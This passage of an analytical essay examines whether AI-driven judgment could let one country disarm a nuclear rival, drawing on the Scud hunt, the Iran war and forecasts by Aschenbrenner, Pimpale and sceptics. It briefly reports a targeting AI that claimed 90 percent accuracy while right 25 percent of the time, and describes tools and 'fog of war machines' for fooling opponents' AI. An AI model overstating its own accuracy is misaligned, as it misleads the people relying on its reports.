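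Britzky and colleagues write that the launchers survived because Iran had spent decades digging tunnels and caves for them, and because the crews had some success in moving away after firing. Iranian air defences also helped. The attackers had destroyed as much as 80 percent of these defences, but small, easily hidden anti-aircraft missiles still made some airspace dangerous, and aircraft can't search for launchers in areas they have to avoid.

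The attackers knew where many of the tunnels were but didn't have enough bombs that could reach the missiles inside. American planners had a limited stock of bunker-busters and wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China, so in many places they bombed the entrances shut instead. They also bombed the bulldozers Iran was using to dig the entrances out. By May, Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz.

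Bombing the entrances was a reasonable way to stretch a small stock of weapons if the aim was to keep Iran from firing for a few weeks, but it did little to get rid of the missiles. A better planner might have made better choices about which sites to destroy completely, but destroying all of them would have taken more bunker-busters. Other weapons were also running short. The United States used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, almost as many as it had left afterwards, and more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about ten times what it buys in a year.

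In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Iran was still armed. An AI can go through a target list faster and add whatever it finds in the data, but it can't add a launcher that has left no trace there. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Cooper may have meant that few of the remaining targets were worth a scarce weapon, so it doesn't prove that the attackers had run out of information. But it suggests that planning speed was no longer limiting them by then.

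The November 2026 assessments cover missiles rather than launchers. American intelligence estimates that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 left, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that officials have low confidence in the number. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) puts this at half of what Iran had before the war. If so, Iran started with 3,000 to 5,000, well above Israel's pre-war estimate of up to 2,500 ballistic missiles, so the two counts probably include different kinds of missile.

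A Western official separately gave a figure of at least 1,700 ballistic missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*. Ynet's *US intelligence* reports that Israeli ministers were told at the end of March that 300 to 400 remained. At 50 new missiles a month, Iran could have added about 400 by November, for a total of 800 at most. The Israeli figure was therefore far too low, or it left out missiles that Iran couldn't get at or that couldn't reach Israel. Even with the AI and sensors of 2026, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than two after allowing for the new missiles.

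### Location, speed and skill

In 2020, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* predicted that AI would make mobile missiles much easier to track by combining drones, satellites, phone data, hacked computers and informers, none of which would be enough alone. Iran was the first big test of something like this. If even half of the 60 percent that Israel claimed in the first week were real kills, the attackers did far better than the coalition in 1991. But drones, satellites and guided weapons had improved for 35 years between the two campaigns, so the improvement can't all be due to Maven. Iran also responded partly by keeping launchers still, deep in tunnels, where better tracking isn't enough to destroy them.

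The attackers' knowledge of where their targets were explains more of the difference between the three campaigns than their resources do. Ukraine had the weakest forces, but it had exact locations and soft targets, and it destroyed more aircraft in one day than the number of launchers the 1991 coalition could prove it had destroyed in six weeks. The coalition had nearly everything except the launchers' locations. Knowing the locations wasn't enough in Iran, where the attackers knew where many of the missiles were but couldn't reach them under mountains.

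Faster decisions help when a target is visible for a short time and the attacker has a weapon nearby. They could have shortened the 50 minutes that commandos in Iraq waited for an aircraft. They were of little use to Ukraine, which had 18 months to prepare, and they couldn't show what was inside a sealed tunnel. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. He says that militaries use these AI systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. An AI with a different goal, such as finding the last hundred launchers, might have allocated the sensors and bombs differently, but nobody has published an estimate of how much that would have helped.

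Good judgment seems to have mattered most in choosing when and how to attack. A mobile launcher in its garage is as easy to find as a parked bomber, and it becomes hard to find only when it leaves. Iraq had dispersed its launchers before the bombing began. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles in a crisis, because doing so could provoke the attack it is meant to survive. If that is right, a surprise attack could resemble Spiderweb more than the Scud hunt. But a government that expects such an attack can keep some of its launchers constantly moving, or in tunnels as Iran did.

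The three campaigns can't establish how much superior judgment is worth, because they differ in almost every respect and nobody can rerun the war with Iran using the same aircraft and an ordinary staff. They are also a biased sample. Spiderweb is famous because it worked, while a similar plot that police stopped at the border might never become public. Maven wasn't a test of the best possible decision-maker, since human officers set its goals and approved its targets.

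These campaigns were fought with conventional weapons, so it is hard to infer from them whether an attack on nuclear forces would succeed. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without hitting it directly, so an attacker using nuclear weapons might have destroyed some of the Scuds while knowing only roughly where they were. But the attackers in Iraq and Iran had weeks to search, could return the next day for whatever they had missed, and could tolerate the damage from missiles that got through. An attacker trying to destroy a country's nuclear forces would have much less time, and a few surviving launchers could destroy the attacker's cities.

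## Why disarming a nuclear power differs from winning a battle

An army can win a battle while most of the enemy's force survives, as the Germans did at Goodwood. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to destroy nearly every weapon, because a single surviving missile can wreck a city.

### How many launchers survive

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, each carrying one missile, and an attacker strikes them all at once. The attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each launcher, whatever happens to the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

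| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent success rate against each one. The attacker has to find, track and hit each launcher, so each of those steps would have to succeed about 99.97 percent of the time.

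Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and better judgment halves the misses. The average number of survivors falls from 5 to 2.5, and the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.6 to 8 percent. Halving the misses again leaves an average of 1.25 survivors and raises that chance to 28 percent. Doubling the results was a triumph in the war against the U-boats, but here two successive improvements of that size still leave a 72 percent chance that at least one launcher can fire back.

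An attacker's odds are better against a small arsenal. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, one survives on average, and there is a 36 percent chance that none do. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) likewise think that the kind of strike that had little prospect of limiting Soviet retaliation might do better against a smaller force.

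They also point out that an attacker could destroy most of the weapons and try to block or absorb the rest. If missile defences stopped half of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing gets through at a 99 percent success rate would rise from 37 to 61 percent. A government convinced that the enemy is about to launch might prefer five incoming missiles to 100, but one that could have peace instead has to compare five with none. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, optimists about deterrence often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. The arithmetic supports this argument, provided the attacker's leaders know the odds.

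### Failures with a common cause

The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent. That is reasonable if the attacker's missiles occasionally malfunction, but less so if the enemy gets a warning or learns to fool the attacker's sensors, since many launchers would then survive together. In each of the following cases the attacker destroys 95 percent on average:

| How failures occur | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Bad outcomes |
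|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each launcher | 5 | 0.6% | More than 10 survive about 1% of the time |
| In ten groups of ten that survive or die together | 5 | 60% | At least 10 survive 40% of the time |
| Success rate is 99% if the attacker's intelligence is sound (90% of the time) and 59% if it isn't | 5 | 33% | About 41 survive 10% of the time |

When failures share a common cause, they tend to happen together, which makes complete success more likely but also means that many more launchers survive when the strike fails. Nobody has ever carried out such a strike, so the attacker can't learn from experience how often this would happen. If the intelligence in the last case were unsound 30 percent of the time instead of 10, an average of 13 launchers would survive.

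Each group of ten is like a submarine, whose missiles all survive or sink together. Dispersing the same launchers over 100 sites instead of ten raises the chance that at least one survives from 40 percent to more than 99 percent.

AI could introduce another common cause of failure. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. The program performed well on data like its training data, which came from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. The test took place in 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved greatly since then. But if one program identifies every target, a single flaw in it can ruin the whole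 strike, whereas separate teams of analysts might make different mistakes. Better judgment would help here in recognising this danger, and the best advice might then be not to attack.

### No second round

In the earlier example with 150 shots, an attacker who could check the results and fire again reduced surviving targets from 12 to 0.5. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power may not be able to do this. Long and Green describe how, during the 1960s, Soviet forces went from needing several hours to launch, even in the best circumstances, to being able to launch within minutes in a crisis. Launchers that survive the first round could fire before a second one arrives, so the attacker has to strike everything at nearly the same time.

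Firing several warheads at each target only partly replaces a second look. Three shots that each have an independent 80 percent chance of success destroy a target 99 percent of the time. But if the launcher left an hour earlier, all three will hit its old location.

The attacker also has to get everything right the first time. In 1991 Iraqi Scuds broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missiles meant to intercept them. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Patriot needed 11 software changes before it could function against these missiles. The Americans had weeks to make those changes, but a nuclear attacker would have no such chance. Peacetime tests might not reveal such problems, because the enemy may keep its best decoys and jammers out of its exercises.

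An attacker can still rehearse part of the operation by following real submarines and launchers for years, checking its predictions of where they will go, and correcting its methods when it loses one. The untested parts are the strike itself and how the enemy's crews behave once they expect an attack.

### How launchers and submarines reduce their exposure

Skill in using forces also helps the side that is hiding its missiles. Missile crews can disperse and move their launchers, keep their radios silent and put out decoys, much as infantry use cover and dispersion. Biddle's reasoning about exposure fits these methods well, although he didn't extend his theory to nuclear war.

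Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker can destroy 95 percent of those whose positions it knows. If it knows all 100 positions, 5 launchers survive. If the crews hide well enough that it knows only 30, about 71 survive. Perfect weapons would reduce the survivors to zero in the first case but only to 70 in the second. As in Biddle's theory, better weapons make little difference against a force that hides well.

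When launchers disperse and move, an attacker has to search or bombard a larger area, as in the Scud hunt. The Russian International Affairs Council explains that the Soviet Union built mobile launchers for this reason. In a crisis they would have spread out over a wide area, often under forest that would hide them and absorb some of the blast, and an attacker would have had to use far more warheads.

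Decoys also use up the attacker's weapons. Suppose the 100 launchers are mixed with 300 decoys, and the attacker can't tell them apart. With 200 warheads that each destroy their target 95 percent of the time, the attacker can target only half of the 400 objects and will destroy about 47 launchers on average. No choice of targets improves on that average unless the attacker has some information that distinguishes launchers from decoys.

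A launcher can also be disguised as a common vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite photographs could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of other trucks. They calculate that an algorithm that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, so an attacker who could narrow the search to a few districts would have fewer false alarms.

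Submarine crews lower their risk of detection by travelling slowly and deep. A fast, shallow submarine makes surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, the submarine makes no detectable waves, so an analyst could not find it in the radar data.

Hiding is easier for missile crews than for Biddle's infantry in one important way. Infantry have to leave cover to take ground, while a launcher only has to survive, receive an order and fire. But receiving orders is a weak point, because an enemy can try to intercept each radio message. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a missile in a silo needs only the command to launch, while a mobile one also has to be told where, when and how to move. Short bursts, changing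 frequencies and buried telephone lines reduce the risk, but relying on telephone lines limits where a crew can go.

Some governments hide their weapons badly. Long and Green quote Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst with access to the intelligence, who called Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" in 1960. None were kept ready on the ground, and loading them took six to eight hours. The Soviet Union could have protected the same aircraft better, much as the Iraqis at 73 Easting could have dug holes for the same tanks. A ruler who distrusts his officers already has reason to avoid dispersing his forces, and has even more when each crew would be driving around with a nuclear missile. So an attacker with excellent judgment would gain most against an opponent with poor judgment, but couldn't count on the opponent's judgment staying poor.

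### Geist's case that AI helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI will aid deception at least as much as detection. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal propose "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. Geist developed the idea in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

He argues that the hider starts with better information than the finder. The hider can photograph its own launchers from every angle, record their radio signals, and test disguises against a simulated enemy. The finder has only fragmentary data, some of which the hider may have planted. AI makes the hider's advantage more useful because one program can generate fakes while another tries to detect them, and both improve in the process. This method already produces photographs of people who don't exist, and it could produce false radar or radio signatures.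 The finder needs examples of genuine signals to detect fakes, so Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hider add fake features to its genuine signals.

Deception can work by keeping the attacker unsure of the truth, even if the attacker never believes anything false. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* explains Geist's "engineered multistability", in which the hider arranges events so that the evidence supports several conclusions and rules out none of them. For example, a convoy leaving a base at night might be carrying launchers, decoys or supplies.

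*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) sets out two reasons Geist gives for doubting that more sensors would solve the problem. First, some data will be wrong or planted, so an analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore. The data can't fully supply that theory, since any data used to check it may also be unreliable. Second, combining reports from many sensors about many moving objects can take more computing time than anybody has.

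If a satellite sees 20 trucks and a drone later sees 20 trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the two sets of sightings, but a computer can easily find the best pairing with a standard method. With a third set of sightings, finding the best combination becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Geist's computational argument is weaker than it sounds, but it matters more for a nuclear attacker than for almost any other user of the same software. As Lin explains, the argument concerns the worst possible case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. A program can also look for a good answer instead of the best one, which often takes far less computing and would normally be enough in an ordinary battle. In a disarming strike against 100 launchers, however, an approximation that misplaces 5 percent of them leaves five to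 fire back.

RAND's 2026 report on AI and future warfare, by Burdette and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about hiding and finding, and recommends that the US military use AI for deception. ScienceBlog describes the report's version of the fog-of-war machine, which would direct swarms of decoys, move real forces when no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. The report adds that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it isn't independent support for his view.

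The evidence on fooling image-recognition software is mixed. Fetter and Sankaran describe research in which changes too small for a person to notice made such software misclassify pictures. The same altered picture often fooled several different programs, and attackers could design one without seeing inside the target program. But RAND researchers who studied the use of such tricks to hide objects from the US military concluded that they are less dangerous than academic papers suggest, because they are hard to design and use in the field, and combining several kinds of sensor weakens them further. This counts against the more exotic forms of deception but not against hiding in general, since the same researchers found that simpler techniques are often cheaper and work better.

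Geist's argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has tested a fog-of-war machine against a first-rate intelligence service. He and Blumenthal concede that commanders have often been reluctant to put effort into deception, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. The hider also knows its own forces but not always what the enemy's sensors can detect, so it may disguise a launcher's shape while some other signal gives the position away.

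Still, the side hiding its forces will probably adopt AI too. Lin notes that new detection methods have repeatedly led to countermeasures, such as the jamming and low flying that aircrews used against radar. Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese companies sell tools that test AI models' defences by attacking them, and that the same tools help the Chinese military practise deceiving an opponent's AI.

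### The evidence that attackers can find hidden forces

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press published the best-known argument that favors the attacker in 2017. (Press also disputed Biddle's explanation of the Gulf War.) They argue that countries protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, and that all three protections are weakening. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today.

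If misses are independent, an attacker in 1985, with a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo with each warhead, would have needed 49 warheads to be 99 percent sure of destroying it. Today it would need two. Against 100 imaginary silos, 200 warheads would leave one survivor on average, provided the owner didn't launch the missiles before the warheads arrived. Almost all of the improvement comes from better equipment, namely missile guidance and the systems a submarine uses to fix its own position. Even the best planners in 1985 could not have made up for the 9 percent chance by choosing targets more cleverly.

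Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden weapons. They say finding mobile forces remains "a major challenge", but that hiding them is harder than ever. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors than in 1991, collects a wider range of signals, and gets the results to commanders faster. Snyder and Pelopidas, in the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), reply that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This reply does not settle whether the submarines of weaker navies, which are generally easier to follow, are becoming vulnerable.

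The limits on satellites come mostly from equipment. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary cameras in orbit can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time, because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and through cloud, but covering a large country takes many satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

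Companies now build small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each covers only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the large satellites would have covered. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones and cost $0.5–1 billion, not much less than the large one. Fetter and Sankaran take seriously the possibility that hundreds or thousands of small satellites might eventually keep a continuous watch. A better planner could point a few satellites at the right roads, but couldn't use those few to watch all the roads at once.

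### Following Soviet submarines

Long and Green provide the best historical evidence that an attacker can find forces generally considered safe. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American submarines regularly followed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for an entire patrol, and collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Cold War analysts generally assumed that missile submarines were untraceable, and the physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly follow a whole fleet of them for long.

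The Americans relied heavily on SOSUS, a network of microphones on the sea floor. Sound travels more slowly as water gets colder with depth, then faster again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend back towards the slowest layer, so they can stay in it for hundreds of miles without fading much. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and quiet American submarines could then search that area. Geography also helped, because early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines carrying them had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were waiting.

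This success depended partly on the microphones, the quiet submarines and the Soviet Union's awkward coastline, none of which came from good judgment at headquarters. In Richardson's search formula, narrowing a target's position tenfold in each direction is worth as much as having 100 times as many patrol aircraft, and no search pattern could match that gain. The co-ordination came closest to pure judgment. When a submarine lost its target, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find it again and pass its position back to the submarine. This was combined arms at sea, and a less practised navy with the same equipment would have lost track of more of the submarines it was following. The software that separated engine sounds from ocean noise falls somewhere between skill and equipment.

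Skill and equipment probably multiplied each other's effects, as at 73 Easting. Nobody can calculate how much each contributed, because no navy with equally good crews tried the same job without such microphones.

American intelligence on Soviet bases in the 1950s is a clearer example of judgment. Most of Marshall's colleagues at RAND dismissed attacks on Soviet nuclear forces because they thought nobody knew where the bases were. The Air Force already knew a good deal, partly from Project Wringer's interviews with people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. His colleagues could have corrected their mistake by using information their own government had, but collecting it had taken interviews with more than 300,000 people.

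The evidence is thinner for mobile missiles than for submarines, which American crews followed for weeks. Long and Green say that the United States invested heavily in tracking these missiles, by intercepting signals and by other methods, with significant success. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires their research but expects critics to object to how often they describe American capabilities with words like "suggestive", "likely" and "could have". Even for submarines, Long and Green take no position on whether a strike would have worked. Following submarines in peacetime doesn't prove that the United States could have sunk them all within minutes of each other while also destroying the missiles on land.

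The Soviet Union also adapted. In the 1970s it began deploying submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, so they no longer had to pass the American barriers. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to go after them there. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) traces the plan's origins in intelligence work, but the plan also came with a major build-up of ships.

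## The dispute over whether superior AI could replace missing hardware

The Americans who tracked Soviet submarines needed microphones on the sea floor as well as good decisions. Most people who predict that AI will let one country disarm another also assume the use of equipment, much of which nobody has built yet.

AI could help an attacker in three ways. It could use better judgment in deciding how to employ the sensors and weapons the attacker already has. It could lower production costs so that the attacker can afford more equipment. It could also invent equipment that works better than what is available now. Evidence that AI can do one of these isn't evidence that it can do another. For example, an AI that halves the price of a satellite may be no better than an ordinary staff at deciding where to point existing satellites.

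### Which route the forecasts rely on

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fired. He expected better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines, and imagined millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, some the size of mice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly describes a monopoly on power based on new ways to see through the ocean, find mobile launchers and stop missiles.

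*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines began its first patrol, the science would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

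*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) bases its argument mainly on cheaper production. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers strikes, missile defences and political pressure by a country with a large technological lead.

| | Better use of existing forces | Cheaper production | New inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Better analysis | Interceptors and drones in vast numbers | Better sensors, tiny drones |
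| Hendrycks and colleagues | | | Ocean sensing, launcher tracking, missile defence |
| Pruet and colleagues | Deeper planning | | Faster research on undersea sensing |
| Pimpale | Surprise attack in peacetime | Satellites, underwater drones, interceptors | More accurate missiles |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Persuasion and gradual pressure | Larger missile defences | Faster interception |

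Without the last two columns, very little would be left of any of these forecasts.

### Pimpale's tenfold cost cut

Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because of its cost rather than physical limits. He expects AI to do most engineering and office work by the mid-2030s, which could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country with the best AI. That country could then afford radar and laser satellites to watch the oceans, and underwater drones to follow the submarines the satellites find. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he adds thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space, and says missile defence makes the scheme viable.

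His main evidence for the cost cut comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48 percent of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work take 21–22 percent. The other 31–51 percent goes to manufacturing and launch. If AI eliminated all research, development and overhead costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold cut would also require manufacturing and launch costs to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

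Pimpale expects those costs to fall, because they include engineers' salaries and overpriced components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he says this is partly because manufacturers sell too few to spread the cost of research, and an order for 100,000 interceptors would fix that without AI. A $10 billion development programme adds $100 million to the price of each interceptor if 100 are built, but only $100,000 if 100,000 are built. Most of the remaining cost is materials, factory work and launches, where AI saves least unless it also improves robots, and Pimpale says his forecast doesn't require better robots. A twofold or threefold saving looks well supported, but a tenfold saving doesn't.

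Pimpale next argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a country that relies on interceptors will run out of money first. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. He also says that current American interceptors work 55 percent of the time. At that rate, a 95 percent chance of stopping one missile takes four interceptors, so even at equal prices the defence would cost four times as much as the missile. That gap would shrink if interceptors became more accurate and grow if the attacker used decoys.

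AI also can't speed up every part of a military programme. If it eliminates a share s of the programme's time, the programme runs at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Pimpale accepts that this limit, a version of Amdahl's law, applies. If flight tests, factory construction and launches take up half of a ten-year programme, even an infinitely fast AI leaves five years of work. Pimpale estimates two to five years between a sufficient lead in AI and readiness to strike. By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the AI may be ready before the mid-2030s. The hardware would still take years.

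### Combining a strike with missile defence

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unlikely that counterforce alone could undermine deterrence. A country with a large technological lead might find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces, but it couldn't be certain enough of success to justify the risk. It might have to use many warheads on wide stretches of ocean, while its rival could buy camouflage and decoys cheaply.

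The essay finds missile defence alone just as doubtful. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are over the wrong part of the Earth. It would take more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. If the number needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, and fewer missiles if they were faster.

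According to the essay, a strike combined with a defence is much more plausible than either alone. If a strike destroys 95 of 100 missiles and interceptors have a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining five, the chance that none gets through is about 60 percent. Either measure alone would almost certainly let at least one through. This combination is the best argument for a disarming AI advantage, but it requires a great deal of hardware.

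The essay also considers how a country with superhuman AI could coerce a rival without attacking its nuclear arsenal. It could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and use propaganda, which needs no new weapons, to convince the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless. But nobody can predict which demand a frightened leader will finally refuse to tolerate, and according to the essay, AI advisers would probably protect leaders from much of the manipulation.

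According to the essay, even an American victory in the AI race probably wouldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has almost no AI industry, so it could keep its missiles and still decline economically until it collapsed, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. In the essay's view, an arsenal mainly gives a country time, which doesn't help if the country has no AI to develop.

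### What the sceptics say

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the best-known case that deterrence will last. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), they argue that AI can't evade the laws of physics. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in 2026, seawater blocks nearly all radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that misses even one submarine fails.

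Pimpale answers that radar satellites can detect a submarine's wake on the surface and that lasers can reach 200 metres down. But he says wakes show only in certain conditions and lasers need clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a slow, deep submarine makes no detectable waves, which also counts against his argument.

Many countermeasures don't require advanced technology. Lalwani suggests nets over roads and decoy vehicles, and Winter-Levy suggests making launchers drive faster. As in the Scud hunt, the area where a launcher could be grows with the square of the distance it can cover, so doubling its speed quadruples the area the attacker has to bombard. An AI that halved the delay between sighting and impact would cancel this out, but it can't speed up a missile already in the air. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out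 that launchers keep moving while information reaches the attacker's weapons and while the weapons fly. He adds that watching submarines would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI.

Pimpale replies that the country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could think of the next. That seems plausible for software, but he concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. The attacker may have to launch more satellites in response to something as simple as more nets.

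Winter-Levy concedes that rivals might not notice a country becoming much better at interpreting data it already collects. They would notice it filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and would have time to react. Improving judgment without adding hardware is therefore the approach most likely to take a rival by surprise. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous windows of vulnerability could open if AI improves faster than other countries adapt.

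Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether superior AI could replace missing hardware. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They note that nuclear weapons are old, simple and not connected to networks, so an AI can't hack them directly. This doesn't stop an attacker from finding the weapons or hacking the systems that send launch orders. Goldstein and Salib also expect frightened governments to give more officers the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A weak state could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous, but a country could adopt them without matching its rival's AI.

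Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also doubts that an early superintelligence could disable everything. He thinks that jamming launch mechanisms with tiny drones, for example, could still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

### The best case for judgment alone

None of these writers keeps the attacker's hardware fixed and asks how much the attacker would gain from better decisions. A favourable case for the attacker would be a surprise attack on a careless defender with a small arsenal, while the defender's launchers are in their garrisons.

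Suppose a country has 30 mobile launchers in six garrisons and no nuclear submarines. Each launcher spends one day in ten on the road, and the crews choose their days independently. The attacker aims two warheads at each garrison, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying everything there. On a randomly chosen day, the attacker has only about a 4 percent chance of destroying all 30 launchers, because at least one is usually on the road. But on about one day in 24, every launcher is in its garrison. An adviser who could recognise such a day from information the attacker already had would raise the chance of destroying them all to 94 percent with the same 12 warheads.

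This gain is far larger than any in the war against the U-boats, but the defender can easily prevent it. If the crews always keep two launchers on the road at unknown places, such a day never comes. The attacker also needs current information about all six garrisons. Some countries may already collect such information but lack the time to use it, since Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can digest.

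Pimpale describes a real plan along these lines. In 2006 Lieber and Press worked out how the United States might destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a surprise attack with existing weapons. To get more submarines within range, they suggested keeping some at sea past their return date while their replacements left on schedule, so that Russia would notice only that a few submarines were late coming home. This is pure judgment, because it puts more submarines within range without adding any to the fleet. But the plan assumed that Russian forces were on low alert, and Pimpale says Lieber and Press made several optimistic assumptions.

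Pruet and colleagues offer the closest thing to a general theory of superior judgment. They define a planning horizon as how many successive decisions ahead a planner can reliably predict consequences. If one side can look ten moves ahead and the other only six, the first can set a trap that closes on the eighth. For example, an attacker might stage a series of exercises that leads a rival to disperse its launchers to places the attacker is already watching. But unlike a chess player, a country that only wants to deter an attack can often decline to move, so it can avoid many traps by following a simple rule, such as always keeping two submarines at sea, whatever the other side does.

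They also ask whether AI could work out secrets from information that isn't secret. Crews who prefer certain roads or bridges may reveal where they will hide next. Choosing hiding places at random would remove most of the pattern, though roads, fuel and crews' habits limit how random the choice can be.

Some of these writers cover parts of this favourable case. Pimpale covers surprise and launchers in garrison, but adds interceptors and satellites and mostly leaves out smaller nuclear powers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* covers small arsenals but not launchers in garrison. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention that the Soviet Union was slow to protect its submarines. Horowitz says an attacker would probably hesitate, but he expressly excludes a true surprise attack from that claim. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss a careless defender.

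### The best case against it

Judgment helps least when the attacker doesn't know where the targets are, has too few weapons, and faces a defender who also has good AI.

The large attack that Lieber and Press planned needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points. China has about 600 warheads, so if it faced the same list, it couldn't aim even one at each point. A clever planner could skip the least dangerous sites, but would have few warheads left for silos that the first warheads missed. More accurate missiles would help, but they are new hardware.

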